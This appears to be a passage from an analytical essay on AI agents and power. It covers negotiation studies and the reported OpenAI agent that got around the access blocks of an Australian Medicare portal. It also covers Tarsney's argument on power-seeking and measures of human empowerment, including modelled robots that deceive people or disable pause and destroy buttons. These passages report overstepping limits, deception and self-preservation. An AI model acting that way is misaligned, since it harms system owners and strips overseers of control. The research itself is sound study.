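To test the last step, researchers would have to measure people's skills before and after months of delegating, and compare the results with those of people who kept doing the work themselves.

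Delegation can also free people from other dependences. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that online platforms have great power over their users and that AI agents could greatly reduce it. For example, an agent that searches twenty shops in a minute gives its user alternatives to the one platform whose results they would otherwise have accepted. Part of the platform's power then passes to the agent's provider. If the same company runs the platform and the agent, the user may gain very little.

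### When one side has the better agent

The other party in a negotiation may have an agent too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another as buyers and sellers. The models negotiated over 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. Buyers had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price.

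Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weak agent costs its user, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. They compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed. Compared with deals between two strong agents, the average price was about 1 to 2 per cent higher when a weak agent bought from a strong one, and 7 to 14 per cent lower when a weak agent sold to a strong one.

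The sellers' average loss of about 9.5 per cent, which Zhu and colleagues describe as reduced profit, is a fall in the sale price, and profit would fall much further. If a product costs the seller 80 and two strong agents settle on 94, the profit is 14. If a weak agent selling the same product gets 9.5 per cent less, the price is about 85 and the profit is about 5. The averages also mostly reflect property deals, since the average price between strong agents was over $1.4 million.

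Some agents failed their users in simpler ways. Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices above its user's budget at a rate of nearly 12 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Many buyers' agents also revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions to do so only if necessary, and some then paid more than the retail price. Buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The user's money, which should have added to their power, instead weakened their bargaining position because the agent disclosed the budget or stopped looking for a better price.

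These were simulated purchases, and several of the models were already old. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods and newer models. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then traded for each employee with a $100 budget, and the employee could not step in. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

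Anthropic ran four markets where AI agents traded for people, three of them only for the study. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Anthropic warns that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

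The people with weaker agents seemed not to notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus gave almost the same rating. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A survey of this size could easily miss modest dissatisfaction, and people may reasonably care more about getting a bicycle they like than about saving $2.45. Still, participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas ordinary users would see only one. Emerson expected people on the weaker side of a relation to try to restore the balance, but they have less reason to try if they don't know they are weaker.

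A skilled user may be able to make up for a weaker agent by giving it better instructions, but the evidence is divided. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's characteristics and instructions do affect how their agents perform. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also cites that work as finding that results vary substantially with the person who delegates.

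A good negotiator also needs information about what its user wants. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each chatted with Claude for about five minutes and then sent an agent to trade a book for them. When the agents had to rank books for their users, they put 61 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

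A stronger agent can gain without taking from somebody else. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) uses as its baseline a game in which people traded coloured chips that they each valued differently. Groups of humans captured only 54 per cent of the possible gains, partly because they preferred cautious or equal swaps. Better agents could find the trades those groups missed. This isn't possible in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, because the two sides bargain over a single price and whatever the buyer saves, the seller loses.

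*Agentic Inequality* (2025) calls large-scale delegation to AI agents a new source of inequality. Rich people have long hired better lawyers and negotiators, but the scale may be new. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers that previously weren't worth the expense. A small supplier that used to get standard terms might then face a strong negotiator over every contract.

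One suggested remedy is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. This would help two people trading second-hand bicycles. It would do less for someone with a weak agent who needs something only a large company sells, because that person would have to get a better agent or go without.

### Programming agents to use social power

The agents in these experiments bargain mainly over price. Pereira, Prada and Santos wanted to build artificial characters that also recognise authority, expertise and the other bases of power that French and Raven had listed. In the 2013 framework, Pereira and colleagues treat each power as a force on the decision of a target, T, about whether to perform an action, C:

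```
force(T, C)  =  utility to T of doing C  −  utility to T of not doing C
                +  the sum, over every power p that T recognises, of
                   probability(p) × magnitude(p)                         (28)
```

The target performs the action if the total is above zero. In one example, a father orders his son to be home by a certain time. A norm requires the son to obey, and the father can also threaten to withdraw the son's allowance. The son would rather stay out, which contributes −5. The norm contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the son thinks there is an even chance that his father will carry out the threat, it contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. The total is −0.6, so he stays out. If he comes to think the chance is 0.8, the threat contributes 3.2, the total rises to 0.6, and he goes home.

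Losing the allowance is one consequence of staying out, so a programmer using the formula could mistakenly count it twice, once as a lower utility and once as a force. The framework also groups reward and coercion together because they work symmetrically. That is adequate for a single decision, but it hides the difference between someone who offers help and someone who threatens harm.

*Towards Social Power Intelligent Agents* (Pereira, Prada and Santos, 2015) partly restores that difference. Its agent first identifies the powers that bear on a situation, then predicts how using one would change its relation with the target. Following French and Raven, it can predict that a reward will make the target identify with it more and that coercion will make the target identify with it less. Finally, it chooses between asking and using a strategy that emphasises one of its powers.

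The researchers put agents designed to be aware of social power into a virtual environment and asked users how aware of it the agents seemed. They report "encouraging evidence" that they modelled this awareness correctly, but don't give the number of participants, a comparison group or any results. Even a strong result would have shown only that the agents were believable characters, which was the project's aim, and not that they could get people to do things.

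The newer agents in Project Deal have no list of powers to consult. They negotiate in ordinary language, following instructions drawn from an interview, and Anthropic measured what they obtained rather than how they came across. One participant asked his agent to negotiate in the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it pleaded hardship while bidding for a folding bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. That is halfway between the two offers, so the plea may have made no difference. With formula 28, one could at least check which force had determined the decision.

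### An agent that didn't have permission

People can also be affected by an agent they never agreed to deal with. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It opened both public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of its requests and the agent found a way around the blocks.

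The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

The agent had executional power over the files but no entitlement. Like a thief who has learned a safe's combination, it used a power that, under formula 2, it did not have.

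The case also complicates the earlier contrast between a print server that rejects unauthorised jobs and a notice that forbids them. The portal's blocks were meant to work like the print server, but they worked like the notice for an agent that could get around them. Whether a safeguard removes an agent's ability or only its permission therefore depends on how capable the agent is, so a safeguard that stops current agents may not stop more capable ones next year.

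Until somebody fixed the portal, the government depended, without knowing it, on the restraint of any agent that could get in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and e-mailed the agency responsible on 10 September, about twelve weeks after the access. The agency noticed the e-mail the next day. Until then, neither the agent nor OpenAI could have used the breach to influence the government, because a threat works only on someone who knows about it. But the government also couldn't protect itself, and it had to rely on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

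OpenAI had an indirect power to research medical spending, because it could start and stop the agent. But it hadn't decided to get into the portal, and it learned of the access only when it reviewed old records. A company can therefore be responsible for what its agent does without having controlled, at the time, the power the agent used. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so we can infer little from this case about how often ordinary users' agents behave this way.

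### Would artificial agents seek power by default?

In the published accounts, the agent went around the blocks to answer a question about spending, and there is no sign in them that it was trying to gain power for anything else. Some researchers nevertheless expect capable AI agents to seek power as a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning a goal that is useful for most final goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines whether power is such a goal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had objected that if we define power as the ability to achieve one's ends, it is trivially useful. Tarsney instead defines power without mentioning the agent's ends. An agent in some position can choose among strategies, and each strategy gives every possible outcome a certain probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a "lottery". The wider the range of lotteries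 an agent can choose from, the more power it has. In the simplest version:

```
t gives more power than t'  =  every lottery available in t' is also
                               available in t, and t offers others too   (29)
```

He then imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about. He represents its goals by drawing a random number for how much it values each outcome. The draw mustn't favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of values, and the agent must care about something. The agent always picks the option with the highest expected value, breaking ties at random.

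Suppose the possible outcomes are a printed report, an e-mailed report and no report, and no agent values the two reports equally. In one position, the agent can only get the e-mailed report. In the other, it can choose between the e-mailed and the printed one. Half of all such agents prefer print, so they take the second position. The other half prefer e-mail, which they can get in either position, so they pick a position at random. In all, three quarters choose the second position, which gives them more power.

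A stronger kind of power gives a stronger result. Suppose one position gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance, while the other lets the agent raise any one outcome's chance to one half, leaving the other two at one quarter each. The second position improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants, so the agent is practically certain to choose it. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

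Tarsney also considers versions that ignore which outcomes an agent controls and count only how much control it has.

| The position with more power offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| All the same lotteries, and others | Chooses it more often than not |
| More in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| The same as the first row, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative |
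| The same as the second row, once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

These results cover several goals that people have suggested AI agents would share. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it can reach whatever outcomes its destruction would have led to, as well as others. Information works similarly. The agent in front of two doors has an even chance of finding the treasure if it must guess. If it can first learn which door is right, it can get the treasure for certain, and it can still ignore what it has learned.

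Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and the definitions often don't rank the resulting positions by power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof uses a pair of positions like these. In the first, an agent can rule out one of three suppliers, leaving the other two equally likely to get the contract. In the second, it can raise one supplier's chance to 60 per cent, leaving the others with 20 per cent each. An agent that objects to only one supplier does better in the first position, where it is sure to be satisfied, than in the second, where its chance is 80 per cent. An agent that likes only one supplier does better in the second, where its chance is 60 per cent rather than 50. Which position more agents choose therefore depends on which goal is more common, and under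 his assumptions either could be.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any agent, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the argument for power-seeking lets us predict much more about future agents if they have a real chance of such power. It lets us predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent wants.

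How far this applies to actual AI systems depends mostly on the assumption that their goals are random, which represents our ignorance of them. But developers train their systems and users give them tasks, so the resulting goals may be far from random. Tarsney allows that future agents may predictably have values that make them avoid power or use it well. An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider this as likely as an attraction to power, but developers can try to change how likely each is.

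Tarsney's definitions concern an agent's power to bring things about, which needn't reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them proposed. Under his definitions, each friend has absolute power over the pizza because the others would in fact defer. In Coalition Logic, an agent has power only if it can succeed whatever the others do, so none of the friends would have it if the others were able to object. If the friends wanted different toppings and stopped deferring, one of them could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it.

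Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it away from others. Dependence explains part of this. If N rents computers that nobody else was using, N can do more, and everyone else in the office can do as much as before. If N buys up every printer, it can also do more, but B now needs N for every printed page. N may have gained equally in both cases by formula 29, so we would have to measure what B can still do to tell them apart.

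## Can people's power be measured so that an AI system can protect it?

To leave people's power intact, an AI system needs a number for each person that falls when that person can do less. For example, B's number should fall once N owns every printer. Researchers have proposed two such numbers, a count of the situations an agent can bring about and a count of the goals a person could reach.

### Counting situations

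Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the first measure, "empowerment", in 2005. They treated the link between an agent's actions and its later situation as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and asked how much information the agent could send through it:

```
empowerment(X)  =  the most information that X's choice of actions
                   can carry about the state that follows            (30)
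```

The unit of empowerment is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the same thing happens whatever X does, X's empowerment is zero. In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states X can reach, as Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013). If B's key card opens four rooms, B has 2 bits of empowerment. A card for eight rooms would give B 3 bits.

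*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. When X's actions determine the result, the information they carry about it equals the uncertainty about the result before X acts. That uncertainty is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely, and X can make them equally likely by picking one course of action that leads to each state and choosing among these at random.

Most calculations assume that the agent fixes all its actions in advance ("open-loop" empowerment). The agent in front of two doors then gains nothing by first looking behind them, because it can't use what it sees. "Closed-loop" empowerment allows the agent to choose later actions based on what it has already observed.

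Formula 30 doesn't include goals, so an AI system can use it without knowing what anyone wants. But the formula also counts situations that nobody cares about.

### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by goals instead. They represent a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all those in which B's report is on paper. A person's "capability" for a goal is the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a small deduction for each step of delay. It resembles the degree of ability in the account of personal power, but the estimate allows for her mistakes and habits and for what other people are likely to do. A person's score is then:

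```
score(X)  =  log₂ of the sum, over every possible goal g, of
             capability(X, g) ^ ζ                                    (31)
```

The exponent is ζ (zeta). The AI system needs a list of goals that X might have, but doesn't need to know which one X has. The printed report stays on the list even if B gives up on it, so B can't raise its score by giving up, although it could under Pratto's definition of empowerment.

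Suppose two people might each want an invoice, a contract, a letter or a poster. The first has a machine with two buttons. One prints the invoice or the contract at random, and the other prints the letter or the poster at random. The second person's machine prints the invoice or the contract, whichever she chooses, but can't print the other two.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for each of the four goals | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
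| Score with exponent 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Score with exponent 2 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With exponent 2, the first person scores no higher than someone who is certain to get an invoice and has no choice about it. Empowerment doesn't separate the two people, because each has one effective yes-or-no choice. (Heitzig and Potham normally also count the person's present situation as a goal already reached. That would raise both scores but keep their order.)

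They derive formula 31 from a list of requirements. The names of the goals mustn't affect the score, a higher capability must raise it, and a goal that is equally reachable in two situations mustn't affect which of them ranks higher. Together these imply that the score depends on a sum with one term for each goal. An unreachable goal must add nothing to the sum. Discounting every capability equally mustn't change the ranking, so each term must be the capability raised to some exponent. If two parts of the world don't affect each other, their scores must add up, which requires taking the logarithm of the sum.

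The most debatable requirement is that moving some capability from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one must raise the score, which means the exponent ζ has to be above 1. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose freely among four outcomes scores 2 bits, and someone who gets one of the four at random, whatever she does, scores −2.

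Reliable options make it easier to plan, but with exponent 2 an AI system will tend to improve what B can already do, even if B wants something else. Suppose B wants its report translated but has only a 0.2 chance of getting that done, compared with a 0.9 chance of getting it printed, and the system can add 0.1 to either. Helping with the printing raises the sum from 0.85 to 1.04, while helping with the translation raises it only to 0.90.

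### What one measure guarantees about the other

Heitzig and Potham prove that the score with exponent 1 is at least as high as empowerment in a world with a single step, if every outcome counts as a goal and the person always chooses the best action. With a larger exponent, the score is at least as high as a version of empowerment that deducts for randomness in the results. In the example with exponent 2, that version is 0 bits for the first person and 1 bit for the second, the same as their scores.

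Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, extend the comparison to many steps. They introduce a quantity between the two, "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

```
a floor computed from score(X)  ≤  goal revelation
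      ≤  information carried by X's actual behaviour
      ≤  empowerment(X)                                              (32)
```

The first step assumes that all the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. An observer who guesses that X wanted whatever X got will be right at least as often as X succeeds on average. Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information. The last two steps hold because X's goal can affect the world only through X's actions, and X's actual behaviour can't carry more information than the most informative behaviour possible.

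The floor can be low. The second person's score of 1 bit guarantees only about 0.21 bits of revelation out of a possible 2. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the one-step result, because the score can exceed empowerment while the floor computed from it does not. In 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, the score averaged 1.23 bits, empowerment 0.59 and the floor 0.27.

Higher empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person is better able to reach her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first has seven switches that affect nothing on her list of four goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second interface lets her reach any of her goals for certain but gives her only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximises empowerment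 gives her the first.

Maximising revelation can fail too. Suppose a person has two goals, and her controls work 90 per cent of the time. If someone secretly swaps the controls, an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about her goal, but she never reaches it. Real users would probably notice the swap and press the other button, so this failure matters most where people get few attempts or little feedback.

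The capability score avoids both failures, but its advantage depends on the list of goals. If every arrangement of the seven switches counts as a goal, the useless interface scores well again. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that listing some goals in many more variations than others distorts the score. They suggest treating every state of the world as a goal instead. Nobody then has to choose the list, but the switch arrangements count as goals again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising capability can game the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

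### From one person to many

An AI system that protects one person's power may reduce someone else's. An assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, for example, leaves her colleagues with nowhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small simulated grids with walls and boxes. They trained an assistant to increase one user's empowerment by moving boxes, then compared a bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. (They calculated empowerment from how the agents actually behaved, rather than from the most informative behaviour.)

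The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective made a large difference, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage. The percentages include any loss, however small, so they don't measure how much bystanders lost. We also can't infer from them how often this would happen in an office, which has more ways around an obstacle than a grid with one corridor.

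Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone the system might affect. They combine the scores as follows:

```
group score  =  − log₂ of the sum, over every person X, of
                2 ^ (−ξ × score(X))                                  (33)
```

If ξ (xi) is 1, a person who can choose among k guaranteed outcomes adds 1/k to the sum, and the system tries to keep the sum small. Two people with two options each give a sum of 1. If one of them is left with a single option, her contribution rises from 1/2 to 1. The other person can't make up for this by gaining options, because his contribution can only fall by less than 1/2. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea that each individual has some minimal rights.

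The protection fails when one more person is added. Three people with two options each give a sum of 1.5. If one loses her last choice and the others rise to five options each, the sum falls to 1.4, which the system counts as an improvement. We can calculate from the general condition that Heitzig and Potham proved in 2026 that protecting everyone's last choice would take a ξ of about 6.7 in an office of 100 and about 33 for eight billion people. At 33, the system would give almost all its weight to whoever has the least power.

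The system also has to weigh the present against the future. In the simplest version of the 2026 formula:

```
long-term power  =  − log₂ of the expected sum, over every future
                    time t, of  γ^t × 2 ^ (−η × group score at t)     (34)
```

γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, so later times count a little less. A larger η (eta) makes the system less likely to accept a bad period in exchange for a good one. The full formula also has a parameter for caution about uncertain futures.

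The system maximises this quantity only "softly", meaning it favours actions with higher values but doesn't always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham chose this because any measure will miss some aspects of power, and a system that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice those aspects.

### What a system with this objective does

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small grid with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door separated the human from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possibility. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The result shows that the objective can produce useful help without the robot guessing what the person wants. But with only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the system would divide power among several people.

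Most of the other results are calculations about simple imagined situations. One is about how many options a robot should offer a person. People make more mistakes with long menus, so in Heitzig and Potham's model the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. If the exponent ζ (zeta) is 2, the best number is about 6 when β is 2 and about 19 when β is 3. A robot maximising empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible.

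People's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces her capability by 1 per cent. Her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and very slightly lower if it asks twice, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

The robot also has a reason to commit itself in advance. Suppose it can either print or bind, and it offers B two buttons. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, B can get whichever it wants and scores 1 bit with exponent 2. If it leaves them unlabelled, B has to guess and scores −1 bit, which is worse than the 0 bits B would score if the robot simply printed without asking. Formula 3 left it unclear whether an agent with unlabelled buttons has the power to print. This score removes the ambiguity because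 it depends on what B would actually do with the information it has.

Other consequences are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot that opens boxes of switches and hands over those with labels that people can read. It keeps the rest because people can't use them and handing them over takes time. The robot ends up with more power than the person it serves, and formulas 31 to 34 do not penalize this unless people lose power as a result.

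The robot may also deceive people. In another example, two people must each choose whether to give way. If only one gives way, that person has a 1/3 chance of success and the other has a chance of 1. If both give way, each has a 3/4 chance. The robot gets both to give way by making each believe that the other won't. With an exponent of 2 and ξ at 1, the group score rises from about −3.3 to −1.8. The robot has used persuasive power over both people, and under the objective, this counts as a gain in their power.

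### Power that lasts only while the AI system helps

The score assumes that the robot will follow its own policy. Suppose B can reach four goals for certain with N's help and only one without it. B then scores 2 bits, the same as someone who can reach all four alone. Dependence theory treats these two people differently because only the first needs N.

The objective can even favour keeping B dependent. If N taught B to do everything itself, with a 0.9 chance of success at each goal, B would score log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.7 bits. That is less than 2 bits, so N would tend to keep serving B rather than teach it.

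Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and say that reducing dependence would take an additional tweak. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they propose making the robot plan as if it might break down at some small rate. Suppose that each goal takes one step and that ξ and η are both 1. A dependent B adds 1/4 to the sum in formula 34 at each step while N works, and 1 after N breaks down. If N teaches B, B adds about 0.31 whether or not N is working. Teaching is better if N expects to be out of action for more than about 8 per cent of the future, weighted by γ. Heitzig and Potham suggest a breakdown rate above 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99 and breakdowns are permanent, N would expect to be out of action for about half of that weighted future, so it would teach B.

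In a second version, the robot allows for the possibility that it will become corrupt and work to reduce people's power. Neither version quite covers a provider who keeps N running but raises its price once B can't manage without it, because N hasn't broken down and the provider isn't trying to minimise B's power. To cover this case, the robot's model would have to include the provider as another agent with its own goals.

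Without such adjustments, the robot also has the most reason to resist being switched off by the people who depend on it most, who are also those who most need a way to control it. Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider a person who can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with a robot's help. The robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. If it expects a 1 per cent chance at each step that she will press each button, it always disables the destroy button, and it disables the pause button too if she could reach only about one goal alone. If it puts the chance of destruction at only 0.1 per cent, it leaves the destroy button working provided she could still reach about 92 goals alone.

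We could measure dependence by calculating each person's score twice, once with the robot's help and once without. B would score 2 bits with help and 0 bits without it, and the difference would show how much B depends on N. The buttons example already uses such a pair of numbers, but only to predict what the robot will do.

The 2025 paper also has the robot predict people's behaviour by assuming that they expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. But the robot calculates their actual chances of success from its real policy, and the score uses only these chances. If the score used the cautious estimates instead, B would get credit for N's help only where N had bound itself to give it. This would be closer to Coalition Logic, in which an agent has a power only if it can succeed whatever the others do.

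Monitoring a deployed system has the same limitation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to calculate a lower bound on goal revelation from the system's logs, using how often people get what they pursue and how many of the listed goals a typical outcome satisfies. If people succeed 90 per cent of the time and each outcome satisfies one of four goals, the bound is about 1.4 bits. They recommend using the bound for monitoring but not for training, because a measurement becomes unreliable when the system is rewarded for it. A fall in the bound could reveal that people are losing power. But if N does all the work, people's success rate in the logs will stay high until N stops.

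### Power to block someone else

Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence what others can achieve, but their formulas have consequences for it. The robot estimates B's capability by averaging over the goals other people might have. If C can cut the electricity but would do so for only one of C's four possible goals, B's chance of printing a page is 0.75.

Because the robot estimates each goal separately, it can also represent a case where C cuts the electricity only to stop complaints. But the robot has to predict C's behaviour correctly. If it predicts that C will never touch the switch, it gives B a full score, even though B depends on C's restraint.

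The treatment of hostile goals is more troubling. Suppose B is equally likely to want to print a page or go home, and C is equally likely to want to stop B's page or go home. If C controls the electricity, C is certain to be able to achieve either goal, while B can always go home but has only a 0.5 chance of getting its page. If B has a battery-powered printer, B can achieve either goal, and C has only a 0.5 chance of there being no page, because B may go home.

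With an exponent of 2 and ξ at 1, the sum in formula 33 is 1/2 + 1/1.25 = 1.3 in both cases. The robot therefore has no reason to give B the battery. Its objective doesn't distinguish B's power over its own report from C's power to prevent that report.

That neutrality is reasonable if C sits beside the printer and wants quiet, but much less so if C simply wants B to fail. Heitzig and Potham consider giving some goals more weight than others, which would let the robot discount spiteful goals. Somebody would then have to decide which of C's goals are spiteful, which would give them some power over C.
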